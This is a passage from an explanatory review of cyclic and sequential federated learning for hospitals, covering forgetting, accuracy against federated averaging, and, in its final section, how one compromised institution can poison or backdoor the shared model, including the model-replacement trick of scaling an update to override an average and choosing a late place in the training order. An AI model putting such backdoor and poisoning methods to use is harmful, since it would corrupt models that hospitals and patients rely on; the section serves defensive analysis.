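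The penalty also makes longer visits worthwhile. On the digits with very uneven labels, plain cyclic training took 37 cycles to reach 75% accuracy with one epoch per visit and 39 with eight, so the extra computation didn't reduce the number of cycles. With the penalty, it took 6 cycles with one epoch per visit and 3 with eight.

The importance estimates add one number per weight, which doubles the size of a model sent without optimiser data. For Denissen and colleagues' network, that means 90 megabytes per hand-over instead of 45. Tuning σ and γ is the harder problem. Song and colleagues used σ = 0.1 for the digits and 10 for the photographs and skin images. On the photographs, σ = 100 removed the oscillation but left the model less accurate. Hospitals that cannot pool their validation data would find it hard to choose between values a hundredfold apart.

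### Preserving the model's outputs

A method called learning without forgetting limits changes to the model's outputs rather than to its weights. An institution that receives the model first runs it on its own records and saves the outputs. During training, it adds a penalty if the new outputs drift too far from the saved ones. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one model (the teacher) guides the training of another (the student). Here, the teacher is the model as the institution received it.

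Huang and colleagues compared this method with five others for continual learning. Three of them penalise changes to important weights, as Song and colleagues' method does. Encoder-based lifelong learning extends the learning-without-forgetting method by also preserving the features the network extracts from an image. Incremental moment matching averages the weights of models from different institutions, either equally or according to importance. In the worked example, an equal average of the models from the two ends of the swing gives exactly 0.

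They used the photographs described above, retinal images grouped by size to stand in for different cameras, and brain-tumour scans from several sources. The first two columns show accuracy, and the third shows overlap with the reference outlines.

| Cyclic training, average of 30 repeats | Photographs, noisy institution last | Retina | Brain tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 50.20% | 72.45% | 0.6708 |
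| Elastic weight consolidation (penalty) | 50.73% | 73.26% | 0.6656 |
| Synaptic intelligence (penalty) | 49.54% | 70.69% | 0.6706 |
| Memory aware synapses (penalty) | 40.05% | 71.90% | 0.6676 |
| Learning without forgetting | 54.67% | 74.35% | 0.7345 |
| Encoder-based lifelong learning | 54.90% | 74.22% | – |
| Moment matching, equal average | 54.17% | 74.53% | 0.6806 |
| Moment matching, by importance | 54.42% | 74.96% | 0.6785 |
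| Pooled training | 55.62% | 79.69% | 0.7381 |

Learning without forgetting was significantly better than no repair on all three, and on the tumour scans it nearly closed the gap to pooled training. None of the three weight penalties gave a significant improvement anywhere. This weakens the case for the approach of Song and colleagues, whose experiments used synaptic intelligence to estimate importance.

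Unlike Huang and colleagues, Song and colleagues added up the importance estimates over the cycle, let them fade, and chose σ separately for each dataset. They also created differences between institutions mainly in the labels, whereas Huang and colleagues' institutions differed mostly in the images. Hospitals with similar patients but different scanners therefore have little reason to expect a weight penalty to help much. Learning without forgetting looks like the better first choice for them. It also has less overhead, since it adds nothing to the hand-over and requires only some extra computation and the tuning of one penalty strength.

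The other successful methods require more computation or data transfer. Encoder-based lifelong learning requires each institution to train and pass on an additional small network, and Huang and colleagues left it out of the tumour experiment because of the computation it required. Moment matching needs the earlier models, or at least a running average of them, which would double the amount of data transferred. On the tumour scans, its averaged models also did very badly in the early hand-overs before recovering.

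Huang and colleagues recommend putting institutions with unusual data at the end of the order, but this makes sense only with a method that reduces forgetting. With one such method, learning without forgetting, accuracy on the photographs was 54.7% with the noisy institution last and 53.6% with it third. Plain cyclic training was more accurate with it third than last. Leaving the noisy institution out lowered accuracy in a single-pass test that started from a good initial model, where learning without forgetting reached 49.9% with all five institutions and 47.6% without the noisy one.

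Some forgetting comes from avoidable design choices. In one single-pass test, Huang and colleagues gave each institution its own final layer but shared the rest of the network. Accuracy was about 20%, versus about 50% with a single shared final layer, even though the images were split at random among the institutions. Later institutions had changed the shared layers, so the earlier institutions' final layers no longer fitted them. Passing on the optimiser's running averages with the model raised accuracy from 49.2% to 51.8%. In cyclic training, most methods did worse if the first institution trained the model until it stopped improving before handing it on.

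### Several earlier models as teachers

A single teacher model cannot pass on what it has already forgotten. The strongest recent results come from *SFedKD* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which uses several teachers. It keeps models that different institutions produced in the previous cycle and uses some of them to guide training in the current one.

A server chooses teachers whose institutions' data together cover all the labels about evenly. The student learns from each teacher how much probability to give the correct label and how to divide the rest among the wrong ones. Teachers from institutions whose mix of labels is similar to the current institution's get more weight for the correct label. Teachers from dissimilar institutions get more weight for the wrong labels, because they were trained on cases that the current institution lacks.

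Xu and colleagues divided each dataset among 100 simulated institutions, drew ten at random for each cycle, and used five teachers. Each institution received only two kinds of image in the CIFAR-10 and skin-lesion tests below, and images from 20 of the 100 categories in the CIFAR-100 test.

| Test accuracy | Plain sequential training | Cyclical weight consolidation | SFedKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, more uneven split | 54.66% | 55.16% | 61.56% |
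| CIFAR-10, less uneven split | 65.40% | 65.63% | 72.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.01% | 32.28% | 40.15% |
| Skin lesions | 62.88% | 59.06% | 65.28% |

The gains of about seven points on the photographs are much larger than the variation between runs. The skin-lesion gain is less certain, because plain training varied by more than five points from run to run. Cyclical weight consolidation barely improved on plain training here and was sometimes worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that different institutions' importance estimates can conflict, which would be a bigger problem with 100 institutions than with four.

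In a separate test on CIFAR-10, plain training reached 50.6%, five equally weighted teachers reached 60.4%, and the full weighting scheme reached 64.3%. A group could therefore weight its teachers equally and keep most of the gain.

With five teachers, each institution would still have to receive six models instead of one, or about 270 megabytes for a network the size of Denissen and colleagues'. Choosing the teachers requires institutions to disclose what share of their records has each label. The method also adds two penalty strengths and the number of teachers to the settings. It relies on a server that collects models from several institutions, and some groups chose cyclic training to avoid such a server.

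*Federated Cross-Incremental Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also distils knowledge from earlier institutions into later ones, but uses secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic protocols for computing a joint result without revealing each party's input. This added protection requires hospitals to run a cryptographic protocol as well as train the model. The method also rearranges the training order every cycle.

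The random orders and short visits in *TriCon-SF* are a simpler approach. Its reported accuracy is high, but the experiments do not include a plain cyclic model for comparison, so they cannot show how much of the accuracy comes from reduced forgetting.

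## Accuracy compared with federated averaging

Forgetting matters only if it makes the finished model worse than those the alternatives produce. Chang and colleagues found that cyclic training nearly matched pooled training, but they did not test federated averaging. In 2018 Sheller and colleagues compared all four arrangements on the same brain scans and found that federated averaging gave better and steadier models than cyclic training. Later theoretical work, however, favours training in sequence, at least when the institutions' data differ greatly.

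### Outlining brain tumours

The scans came from BraTS, a public collection of brain-tumour images from several hospitals. The model had to mark the whole tumour region, including the swelling around it. Sheller and colleagues measured the overlap with the experts' outlines by the Dice score:

Dice = 2|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|)

P is the set of pixels the model marks, and T is the set the experts marked. If the model marks 80 pixels, all of them inside an expert outline of 100, the score is 160/180, or 0.89. When specialists outline the same tumours, their outlines score about 0.85 against one another, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a model that scores 0.85 matches an expert's outline roughly as well as another expert would.

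Pooled training reached 0.862. The table shows the mean and standard deviation for the other methods, first with the patients kept at their original institutions and then with them divided at random.

| Institutions | Patients at each | Federated averaging | Cyclic training | Single-pass training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, real split | 3 to 70 | 0.852 ± 0.002 | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.803 ± 0.042 |
| 4, random split | 44.5 on average | 0.862 ± 0.003 | 0.843 ± 0.011 | 0.841 ± 0.004 |
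| 8, random split | 22.2 on average | 0.865 ± 0.002 | 0.839 ± 0.016 | 0.823 ± 0.014 |
| 16, random split | 11.1 on average | 0.863 ± 0.002 | 0.820 ± 0.032 | 0.820 ± 0.018 |
| 32, random split | 5.6 on average | 0.857 ± 0.001 | 0.809 ± 0.023 | 0.701 ± 0.058 |

The cyclic figures cover every cycle of every run, including the weak ones. Sheller and colleagues reported them this way because cyclic training has no built-in way to identify which cycle produced the best model. On the real split, the best cyclic models reached 98.7% of the pooled score, the same as federated averaging, but a group that stopped at an arbitrary cycle might not get a model that good.

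On the random splits, federated averaging beat even the best cyclic models. Cyclic training had matched pooled training across Chang and colleagues' 20 random hospitals, but those hospitals had 300 patients each. With fewer than six patients per institution, the datasets differ considerably by chance even under a random split, and the model has many more institutions to visit before it returns to any of them.

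Federated averaging also needed more rounds with 16 or 32 smaller institutions, partly because one epoch on a handful of patients changes the model very little. Its final score was still within 1% of the pooled score.

The comparison slightly favours pooled training. The pooled score is the best of several runs, whereas the others are averages. The real split also left 165 patients for training, against 178 for the pooled model, because the researchers set aside more patients for validation. Keeping the data apart may therefore reduce accuracy by less than the difference in the table.

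### Choosing which model to keep

Federated averaging gives the group scores from every institution's validation data, so the group can keep the best model. A basic cycle doesn't provide these scores. According to Sheller and colleagues (2020), Chang and colleagues instead kept the last model after a fixed number of cycles. This works if the model rarely gets worse, as was the case with Chang and colleagues' randomly divided data. With data from ten real institutions, Sheller and colleagues saw the score rise and fall in a roughly repeating pattern as the model moved from one institution to the next.

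They therefore tested two ways of choosing a final model. In both, each institution saves the version that scored best on its own validation data during training. Under the "random local" rule, the group picks one of these saved versions at random. Under "best local", the institutions share their saved versions, test each one on everyone's validation data, and keep the one with the best overall score.

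With ten institutions, best local takes 90 extra transfers, because each of the ten saved versions has to reach the other nine institutions, but the group does this only once. Testing the current model everywhere after every cycle adds eight transfers per cycle, so best local requires fewer extra transfers if training lasts at least 12 cycles.

The 2020 study used 210 patients from ten institutions, each with between 4 and 88. The "global validation" column below combines all ten institutions' validation sets. For the next column, the researchers left out one institution at a time, trained on the other nine, and tested the model on the missing institution's patients. The last three columns show results on further test scans: 55 from the BraTS challenge, 18 from Washington University and 29 from the MD Anderson Cancer Center.

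| Dice score | Global validation | One institution left out | BraTS test | Washington University | MD Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.862 ± 0.007 | 0.840 ± 0.006 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.828 |
| Federated averaging | 0.857 ± 0.007 | 0.835 ± 0.006 | 0.858 | 0.771 | 0.820 |
| Cyclic, best local | 0.853 ± 0.006 | 0.831 ± 0.012 | 0.855 | 0.775 | 0.820 |
| Cyclic, random local | 0.824 ± 0.035 | 0.804 ± 0.031 | 0.840 | 0.758 | 0.808 |
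| Single-pass training | 0.825 ± 0.007 | 0.785 ± 0.023 | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.781 |
| Largest institution alone | 0.824 | – | 0.826 | 0.731 | 0.773 |

On the global validation data, best local scores higher than random local, by almost nine-tenths of the difference between random local and federated averaging. The test scans give a fairer comparison, because best local and federated averaging both used the global validation data to choose a model. On the test scans, the two methods score almost the same. Best local is 0.003 behind federated averaging on the BraTS scans, level with it at MD Anderson and 0.004 ahead at Washington University.

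The random rule probably does badly because some institutions have hardly any validation data. The researchers set aside about a fifth of each institution's patients for validation, which meant one scan at the institution with four patients and 17 or 18 at the one with 88. A version that happened to do well on that single scan is as likely to become the final model as one that did well on 17 or 18.

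With this rule, the cyclic model does no better on global validation than the single-pass model or a model trained only at the largest institution. It does better than both on the three outside test sets, so the other institutions' data helped it generalise.

Best local is less dependable than its mean suggests. When the researchers left out one institution at a time, its standard deviation was 0.012, twice that of federated averaging. Sheller and colleagues report that best local fell further behind and varied more in a harder test with artificially arranged institutions. For a group that trains only one final model, this spread matters as well as the mean.

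They found that averaging improves fastest per epoch, but they defined an epoch differently for each method. An epoch was one institution's pass over its data in cyclic training and a simultaneous pass by all ten institutions in federated averaging, so an epoch of averaging included ten times as many passes. If they applied the same definitions to their limit of 200 epochs, the cyclic models had at most 20 cycles and the averaged models up to 200 rounds.

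### A theory in favour of sequential training

Li and Lyu (2024), in *Sharp Bounds for Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, reach a more favourable conclusion using a different approach. They extend their earlier *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, which gives upper bounds on how far each method can still be from the best shared model after R rounds or cycles. Each bound is a sum of terms for the noise in small batches, the differences between institutions and the distance from the starting weights to the best shared model.

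For sequential training on bowl-shaped losses, the term for differences between institutions is, apart from constant factors,

L ζ² / (μ² M R²)

M is the number of institutions, L is an upper limit on how sharply the losses curve, and μ is a lower limit. ζ² is the squared length of the gradient of each institution's loss at the best shared model, averaged over the institutions. In the two-institution example from the previous section, the gradients at x = 0 are +1 and −1, so ζ² is 1. If the best shared model were also the best for every institution, ζ² would be 0.

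The corresponding term for federated averaging is the same without M. With ten institutions, it is ten times as large.

Sequential training gains this factor by visiting the institutions in a new random order each cycle. Suppose both methods move the model about equally far per round. Averaging divides the institutions' steps by M, so a chain of ten institutions needs steps only a tenth of the size. Each institution pulls the model towards its own best weights, but in a random order these pulls partly cancel, and their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of institutions, about 3.2 for ten. The model in the chain therefore drifts about 3.2/10, or 0.32, times as far as an institution's copy does in federated averaging. The error depends on the square of the drift, which gives a factor of about 0.1, or 1/M.

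Because the formula contains R², averaging needs √M times as many rounds to make its term equally small, or about 3.2 times as many for ten institutions. Li and Lyu argue that comparing rounds with cycles is fair because a round and a cycle take the same total computation. However, with ten equally large institutions, a cycle lasts ten times as long as a round, so the chain would take about 3.2 times as many hours as averaging, even though it would need fewer cycles.

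The bounds have a different form for losses that are not bowl-shaped, such as those of neural networks, but M still reduces the term for sequential training and the ratio of rounds is again √M. The advantage also fades with long training, because the largest noise term is the same for both methods and shrinks only in proportion to 1/R (or 1/√R for other losses), eventually outweighing the term in which they differ.

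### When averaging does better than its bound

An upper bound covers the worst problem that its assumptions allow, and a method may do much better on others. Li and Lyu prove that their bounds for sequential training are tight for bowl-shaped losses and many rounds, meaning that some problems are as hard as the bounds allow. This does not show which method will perform better on a particular problem.

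The bounds are misleading for the two-institution example, where averaging finds the exact best shared value because both losses have the same curvature. In *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, Li and Lyu compare this pair of losses with another, x² + x and −x. Both pairs have the same average, x²/2, and the same ζ², but in the second pair only x² + x is curved.

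In this example, each visit takes ten steps, with a learning rate of 0.1 for averaging and half that for sequential training, as their theory suggests. On the second pair of losses, averaging settles at 0.62 instead of 0. Institution 2's gradient is always −1, so its ten steps move the weight up by 1 wherever it starts. Institution 1's gradient has the opposite sign and shrinks as the weight approaches −0.5, so the two institutions' updates no longer cancel at 0. With a random order each cycle, sequential training has a typical error of about 0.17 on both pairs, which is worse than averaging on the first pair and much better on the second.

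In the later paper, Li and Lyu simulated ten pairs of losses, including some whose curvature changes with x. Sequential training did better on eight, and averaging did better on the two where the curvature was the same at both institutions and at every x. ζ was 10 in one of those two, so large differences between the institutions' gradients were not enough to harm averaging. Li and Lyu acknowledge that the existing bounds leave out much of the benefit of averaging and suggest that future theory should take more account of curvature.

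One informal explanation is that federated averaging makes fewer updates than sequential training, but in more accurate directions. When institutions are extremely different, neither method's updates go in accurate directions, so the number of updates matters more. When the differences are moderate, the accuracy gained by averaging can matter more.

### Experiments with hundreds of participants

In *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, Li and Lyu divided the CIFAR-10 image collection among 500 simulated participants and CINIC-10, a similar collection, among 1,000. Each participant had images from only one or two of the ten classes. In each of 4,000 rounds, ten randomly chosen participants trained the model, either one after another or in parallel. The models included VGG-9 and ResNet-18, two standard image-recognition networks.

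| Test accuracy, 20 steps per visit | One class each: averaging | One class each: sequential | Two classes each: averaging | Two classes each: sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | 62.00% | 72.61% | 78.88% | 82.18% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.58% | 76.97% | 82.27% | 84.90% |
| CINIC-10, VGG-9 | 45.98% | 58.71% | 53.41% | 59.78% |

With one class per participant, sequential training was far more accurate than federated averaging, by 32 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With two classes, that lead fell to less than three points, and Li and Lyu report that averaging can be as good or slightly better, for example on CIFAR-10 with 50 steps per visit. Longer visits lowered the accuracy of both methods when each participant had only one class. At 50 steps, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 34.29% with averaging and 68.91% with sequential training.

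The later paper added participants with five classes and used visits of five steps. On CINIC-10, sequential training's lead shrank from 9.3 points when each participant had one class to 5.4 with two and 2.4 with five. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, it shrank from 1.8 points to 1.1 and then 0.2. The trend is clear, although the 0.2-point lead is well within the variation between results.

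All these comparisons run both methods for the same number of rounds rather than the same amount of time, so they do not show which method produces the better model by a given deadline.

### Why the results differ

The hospital studies and the photograph experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the comparison.

| | Sheller and colleagues | *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* |
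|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 real institutions, or 4 to 32 simulated ones | 500 or 1,000 simulated |
| Training in each round | all of them | 10, drawn at random |
| Differences in data | source hospital and number of patients | only one or two classes each |
| Order of training | same every cycle, smallest first (2020) | new random order every round |
| Learning rate | the same for both methods | tuned for each method |
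| Model scored | every cycle (2018) or a selected version (2020) | average over the last 100 rounds |

The mix of labels is probably the most important difference. Every brain scan in the tumour studies contained both tumour and healthy tissue, so every institution could teach the model to recognise both. A participant whose photographs all belong to one class can only teach the model to give the same answer every time. Hospitals rarely differ that much, but they can, for instance if a specialist centre has only patients with a disease and a screening programme has mostly healthy people.

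Federated averaging also loses one of its strengths when only a few participants train in each round, because the average no longer draws on everyone's data. If each participant has one of ten equally common classes, ten random participants cover about 6.5 classes on average, so a round typically misses several classes, and the missing classes change from round to round. In the tumour studies, every institution contributed to every average. Sequential training is also affected by missing classes, and in Li and Lyu's theory both methods incur the same penalty when only some participants train. Ten hospitals that all take part avoid this penalty.

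The learning rate may have put cyclic training at a disadvantage in the tumour studies. Sheller and colleagues used the same rate for all methods, whereas Li and Lyu tuned each method separately. Cyclic training tends to need a lower rate, which would also have reduced the swings between institutions. Sheller and colleagues did not tune the rate for federated averaging either, but averaging the institutions' updates already makes the steps smaller.

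Neither group of experiments settles how well a fixed order would do with well-chosen learning rates. The number of participants alone does not explain the disagreement, because cyclic training got worse with more institutions in the 2018 study, yet sequential training did better than federated averaging with 500 participants on CIFAR-10. In the 2018 study, though, a model passed through all 32 institutions before returning to the first, whereas Li and Lyu's chains were only ten participants long.

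Choosing which model to keep matters in both settings. With ResNet-18 and one class per participant, the CIFAR-10 results had a standard deviation of nearly five points for both methods. Li and Lyu averaged results over the last 100 rounds and used a shared test set. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but it does not give a group one model to use. A group training sequentially would still need a selection rule like best local.

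The tumour studies are more relevant to a small group of hospitals whose patients have a similar range of conditions. For such a group, federated averaging is the safer choice, though cyclic training can be nearly as accurate if the group chooses the final model carefully. The case for sequential training on accuracy is strongest when institutions have few labels in common, but the large gains come from experiments on photographs and have yet to be shown in a real medical group.

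### Heart recordings and human decisions

Two comparisons outside brain imaging suggest that the length of each visit matters as much as the choice between averaging and cycling.

Baumgartner, Veeranki and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction and Comparison of Novel Decentral Learning Schemes with Multiple Data Pools*, trained models to recognise 13 kinds of finding in electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They used four pools of data, with 22,353, 10,344, 10,330 and 74 recordings. Their "batch-wise sequential learning" is similar to cyclic training, but the model trains on only one batch, containing 2% of a pool's training data, before it moves to the next pool.

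| Training | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.872 |
| Weighted average of four separate models' outputs | 0.837 |
| Batch-wise sequential | 0.836 |
| Federated, weighted by size and performance | 0.823 |
| Federated, equal weights | 0.818 |
| Largest pool alone | 0.817 |
| Single-pass | 0.802 |

Batch-wise training beat both federated versions and had the best average rank of the decentralised methods across six measures. However, it needs 200 hand-overs per epoch, or 10,000 over the 50 epochs, while the federated versions need 400 transfers in total. Averaging the outputs of four separately trained models did equally well on this measure with almost no communication, so the extra communication is hard to justify from the ECG results alone.

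The equal-weight version is also a poor approximation of ordinary federated averaging, because it gives the pool of 74 recordings the same weight as the pool of 22,353. Baumgartner and colleagues' weighted version is closer, although it also accounts for how well each pool's model performs.

Zhang, Vashisht and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of distributed machine learning methods*, used much longer visits. Their data came from 617 people at ten laboratories who had played the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test in which players repeatedly choose from four decks of cards. Two decks make money in the long run and two lose it. The model had to predict each player's next choice, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

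The model trained on pooled data predicted 55% of choices correctly, and the best model from a single laboratory predicted 49%. Federated averaging and cyclic training both reached 53%, and single-pass training reached 52%. Cyclic and single-pass training achieved these results when they visited the smallest laboratory first. When they visited the largest first or used a random order, neither method beat the best single-laboratory models.

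The models were equally accurate, but they behaved differently when Zhang and colleagues had them play the game. Players simulated by the pooled and federated models chose the profitable decks more often than the losing ones, as the human players had. Those simulated by the cyclic model showed no significant preference. A group that wants a model of human behaviour would therefore have reason to prefer federated averaging.

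The cyclic model trained for 50 epochs on each visit to a laboratory and completed only five cycles. Models trained at a single laboratory started to overfit after 10 or 20 epochs, so each visit continued long after more training on that laboratory's data had stopped being useful. Shorter visits might have narrowed the difference in accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues did not test them.

*Investigation of distributed learning for automated lesion detection in head MR images* compared federated averaging with cyclic training for detecting aneurysms and brain metastases, using three datasets for each task. The distributed models performed at least as well as those trained on pooled data, but again no single method was best for both tasks. The study used a different network for each task, which may partly explain this difference.

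### Recent comparisons and combined methods

In 2025, *Exploring Federated Learning for Thermal Urban Feature Segmentation* compared ways of training a model to outline urban features in thermal images. It tested cyclic training against federated averaging and swarm learning, in which the participants do the averaging themselves without a permanent central server. The results suggest that swarm learning may learn better features than cyclic training. Cyclic training worked better when it started with the city that had less data, consistent with the smallest-first order that worked best for Sheller and colleagues and for Zhang and colleagues.

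Methods that reduce forgetting can change how cyclic training ranks against federated averaging. Xu and colleagues report that SFedKD, their method with several teacher models, outperformed existing parallel methods on five datasets. A comparison between federated averaging and plain cyclic training therefore may not apply to a group that can run the extra models and the server that SFedKD requires.

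FedRW, the method in *Joint Optimization for Federated Learning and Transmission over Unreliable Wireless Networks* (2026), combines the two approaches by sending models along several chains of participants and then averaging the results. On handwritten digits with very uneven labels, it was more accurate than federated averaging and converged faster for the same amount of communication. Random chains worked well because they mixed participants with different data. When the differences are extreme, the paper suggests grouping participants with similar data and then building each chain from different groups.

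The usual weighting by data size can give too much influence to the few participants that trained last in a chain, because the chain's final model leans towards them but its weight counts all the chain's data. Weighting the chains equally avoids this. Several short chains can run at the same time, which makes a round faster than one long cycle, but the group again needs someone to collect and average the models.

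## How one compromised institution affects those that follow

The accuracy comparisons assume that every institution trains honestly, on sound data and with working software. A group of ten or twenty hospitals cannot be sure of that. The damage one bad participant can do depends on how its weights enter the shared model. Federated averaging combines them with everyone else's, whereas in cyclic training the next institution receives them as the whole model.

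### Who may be compromised, and what they control

An institution can be compromised without anyone in charge intending harm. An employee may tamper with the model, an intruder may take over the computer that trains it, or a supplier may ship malicious software. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, consider an attacker who never sees the training records and only changes the code that calculates the loss. Such an attack could affect several institutions at once if they all ran the same scripts, as the two hospitals in Remedios and colleagues' study did.

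The simplest case to analyse is one compromised institution among M. It controls its own records and labels, its training software, and every number it sends on, including the optimiser's running averages if the group passes them along. It sees the model on each of its turns and usually knows the training order. It cannot read or change other institutions' data, or interfere with their training. Proofs usually assume the worst case, a Byzantine node, which can send any model.

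Attacks can also come from a relay server or the connection between two institutions, and a model file can carry malicious code. However, *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) states that poisoning most often comes from a participant. The participant can poison its data by changing training examples or their labels and then train as usual, or it can alter the weights directly. Direct alteration is at least as powerful, because poisoned data can do harm only by changing the weights.

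The damage takes three main forms. Sabotage makes the model useless or stops the training. A backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker whenever the input has a certain feature, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan, without changing its other answers. The third form is accidental, as when a hospital swaps two labels or feeds in images at the wrong scale. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) also lists participants who unintentionally send defective updates among the threats.

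The next institution has a chance of noticing sabotage and most accidents because they lower accuracy on ordinary data, but a backdoor may not lower it. In one experiment on handwritten digits in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025), accuracy on normal images rose from 99.1% to 99.5% over 1,000 rounds, although an attacker was planting a backdoor during the first 300.

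### Dilution and comparison

When a server averages updates from M equally large institutions, it reduces a tampered update to 1/M of its size and can compare it with the others. Cyclic training neither shrinks a tampered update nor allows this comparison.

Averaging can also spread the damage to everyone, however. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, point out that if the server fails to filter out a poisoned update, it reaches every participant within a single round, whichever one sent it. In a cycle of ten institutions, a tampered model needs nine hand-overs to reach everyone. Cyclic training therefore spreads tampering no further than averaging does, and its extra risk comes from not diluting a tampered update with others or comparing it against them.

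The difference is largest for small institutions. Cyclic training gives them more influence than averaging does, and a compromised small hospital gains that influence too. (Weighting by size has its own weakness, because, as Neves notes, a dishonest participant can claim to have more records than it does.)

Related schemes have similar problems. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a scheme in which institutions take turns training part of a network. A malicious institution sends a backdoored update to a server, which forwards it to the next institution. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing* (2025) covers averaging around a ring, where participants find it hard to detect malicious updates because they deal only with their immediate neighbours.

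Attackers can overcome the dilution if the server takes a plain average. *G²uardFL* (2023) explains that averaging cancels most of the effect of poisoned data and makes the shared model forget the backdoor, so attackers began altering the weights directly to amplify the backdoor. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known version, model replacement, in which one participant's update overrides the average. On a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised ones were enough for the backdoor to work half the time, compared with 400 when attackers only poisoned the training data.

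When ten institutions are weighted equally, averaging divides each one's change by ten, so an institution that first multiplies its change by ten adds the full original change to the average. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* includes a short proof that one participant can force a plain average to any value. The participant would need to know what the others are sending to do this exactly, but it can make a good estimate from the previous round.

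A server can prevent this by limiting how much any one update counts. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) explains that robust aggregation caps each update's effect, so an attacker gains nothing by enlarging an update beyond that cap. In cyclic training, the next institution starts from the attacker's model, so even ordinary training on poisoned data passes on the full change, and the attacker doesn't need to enlarge it.

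### A simplified model of spread and decay

The one-weight example of forgetting also shows how tampering fades. The shift is the difference between the tampered model's weight and the weight it would have had without tampering. Each visit to an honest institution multiplies the shift by the same factor as before, r = (1 − η)^K, because the same training brings the two weights closer together. This holds even if the institutions have different best values.

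Suppose one of ten institutions tampers with the model once, adding a shift of 10. With η = 0.1 and ten steps per visit, r is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The next three institutions in the chain then pass on shifts of about 3.5, 1.2 and 0.4.

Under federated averaging, the nine honest models have no shift, so the averaged model's shift starts at 10/10 = 1. The next three rounds reduce it to 0.35, 0.12 and 0.04. If all the institutions are the same size, a visit lasts as long as a round, so at any time after the tampering the chain's shift is ten times that of the averaged model.

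This decay depends on training with honest data pushing the weight back. Suppose the tampered weight matters only for images with a particular mark, and no honest institution has such images. Then honest training produces no gradient to correct the weight, so r is 1. The chain keeps the full shift of 10 however many institutions train the model afterwards, and averaging keeps its shift of 1.

Averaging loses some of its advantage if the attack continues. Suppose that the compromised institution returns a model with a shift of 10 in every round. If honest training leaves the shift alone, the average moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 10 each time and reaches

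10 × (1 − 0.9^10) = 6.5

after ten rounds. If honest training opposes the change, with r = 0.35, the average settles at about 1.5. Enlarging the updates would raise either figure, unless the server limits them.

The model is very simple. A real backdoor involves many weights at once, and its success does not rise in proportion to their shift. The shift must be large enough to change the trained model's answer, so a shift diluted to a tenth may have no visible effect. In that case, averaging would offer more protection than the figures indicate.

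Some faults persist in both schemes. If a calculation at one institution overflows and fills the model with invalid numbers, more training will not repair it. Neither will averaging, because an average that includes an invalid number is also invalid. This kind of failure is at least easy to detect.

### The compromised institution's place in the order

If a compromised institution trains last in the final cycle, no honest training follows before it hands over the model. The table shows how much shift remains at the end of the cycle when one of ten institutions adds a shift of 10.

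| Place of the compromised institution | Ten-step visits, r = 0.35 | One-step visits, r = 0.9 | Honest data never exercise the change, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ninth | 3.5 | 9.0 | 10 |
| Eighth | 1.2 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Seventh | 0.4 | 7.3 | 10 |
| First | 0.0008 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Average over all ten places | 1.5 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Federated averaging, after that round | 1 | 1 | 1 |

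When each institution trains the model for ten steps per visit, tampering at any of the first seven positions leaves a smaller shift than it would under federated averaging. Honest institutions that train later overwrite the tampering, through the same forgetting that erases useful learning from earlier hospitals. With one step per visit, tampering at any position leaves a larger shift than under averaging, because short visits, the simplest protection against forgetting, also preserve the tampering.

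Some direct evidence from cyclic training suggests that bad data do more harm when the institution holding them trains last. Huang and colleagues' models were about two percentage points less accurate when the institution with noisy images trained last instead of third. The difference is small, but noise is a mild fault compared with a deliberate attack.

A fixed order makes the last institution an obvious target. In Sheller and colleagues' smallest-first order, that is always the institution with the most patients. If the order is redrawn at random every cycle, one compromised institution out of ten has only a one-in-ten chance of training last in the final cycle. This assumes that it cannot influence the draw, but in NVFlare's peer-to-peer version, the last institution in each cycle can.

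The group may keep a version of the model other than the last one. Under Sheller and colleagues' "best local" rule, a compromised institution could submit a saved version with a backdoor that ordinary validation scores would not reveal. If the group kept that version, later honest training would not protect it, whatever the training order.

In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) analyse a related situation in which a model's owner picks one outside trainer at random for each training step. They call the fading of a backdoor under honest training "absorption". In their analysis, the attacker needs τ consecutive malicious steps to plant a backdoor, which then survives at most π consecutive honest steps.

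If one trainer in ten is malicious and planting the backdoor takes three malicious steps (τ = 3), the attacker has to wait 30 training steps on average, even if honest steps do not undo partial progress. If each honest step erases that progress, the average wait is 1,110 steps. Seddik and colleagues prove that the attacker's chance of success tends to zero when the owner combines absorption and random selection with occasional checks of the trainers' work.

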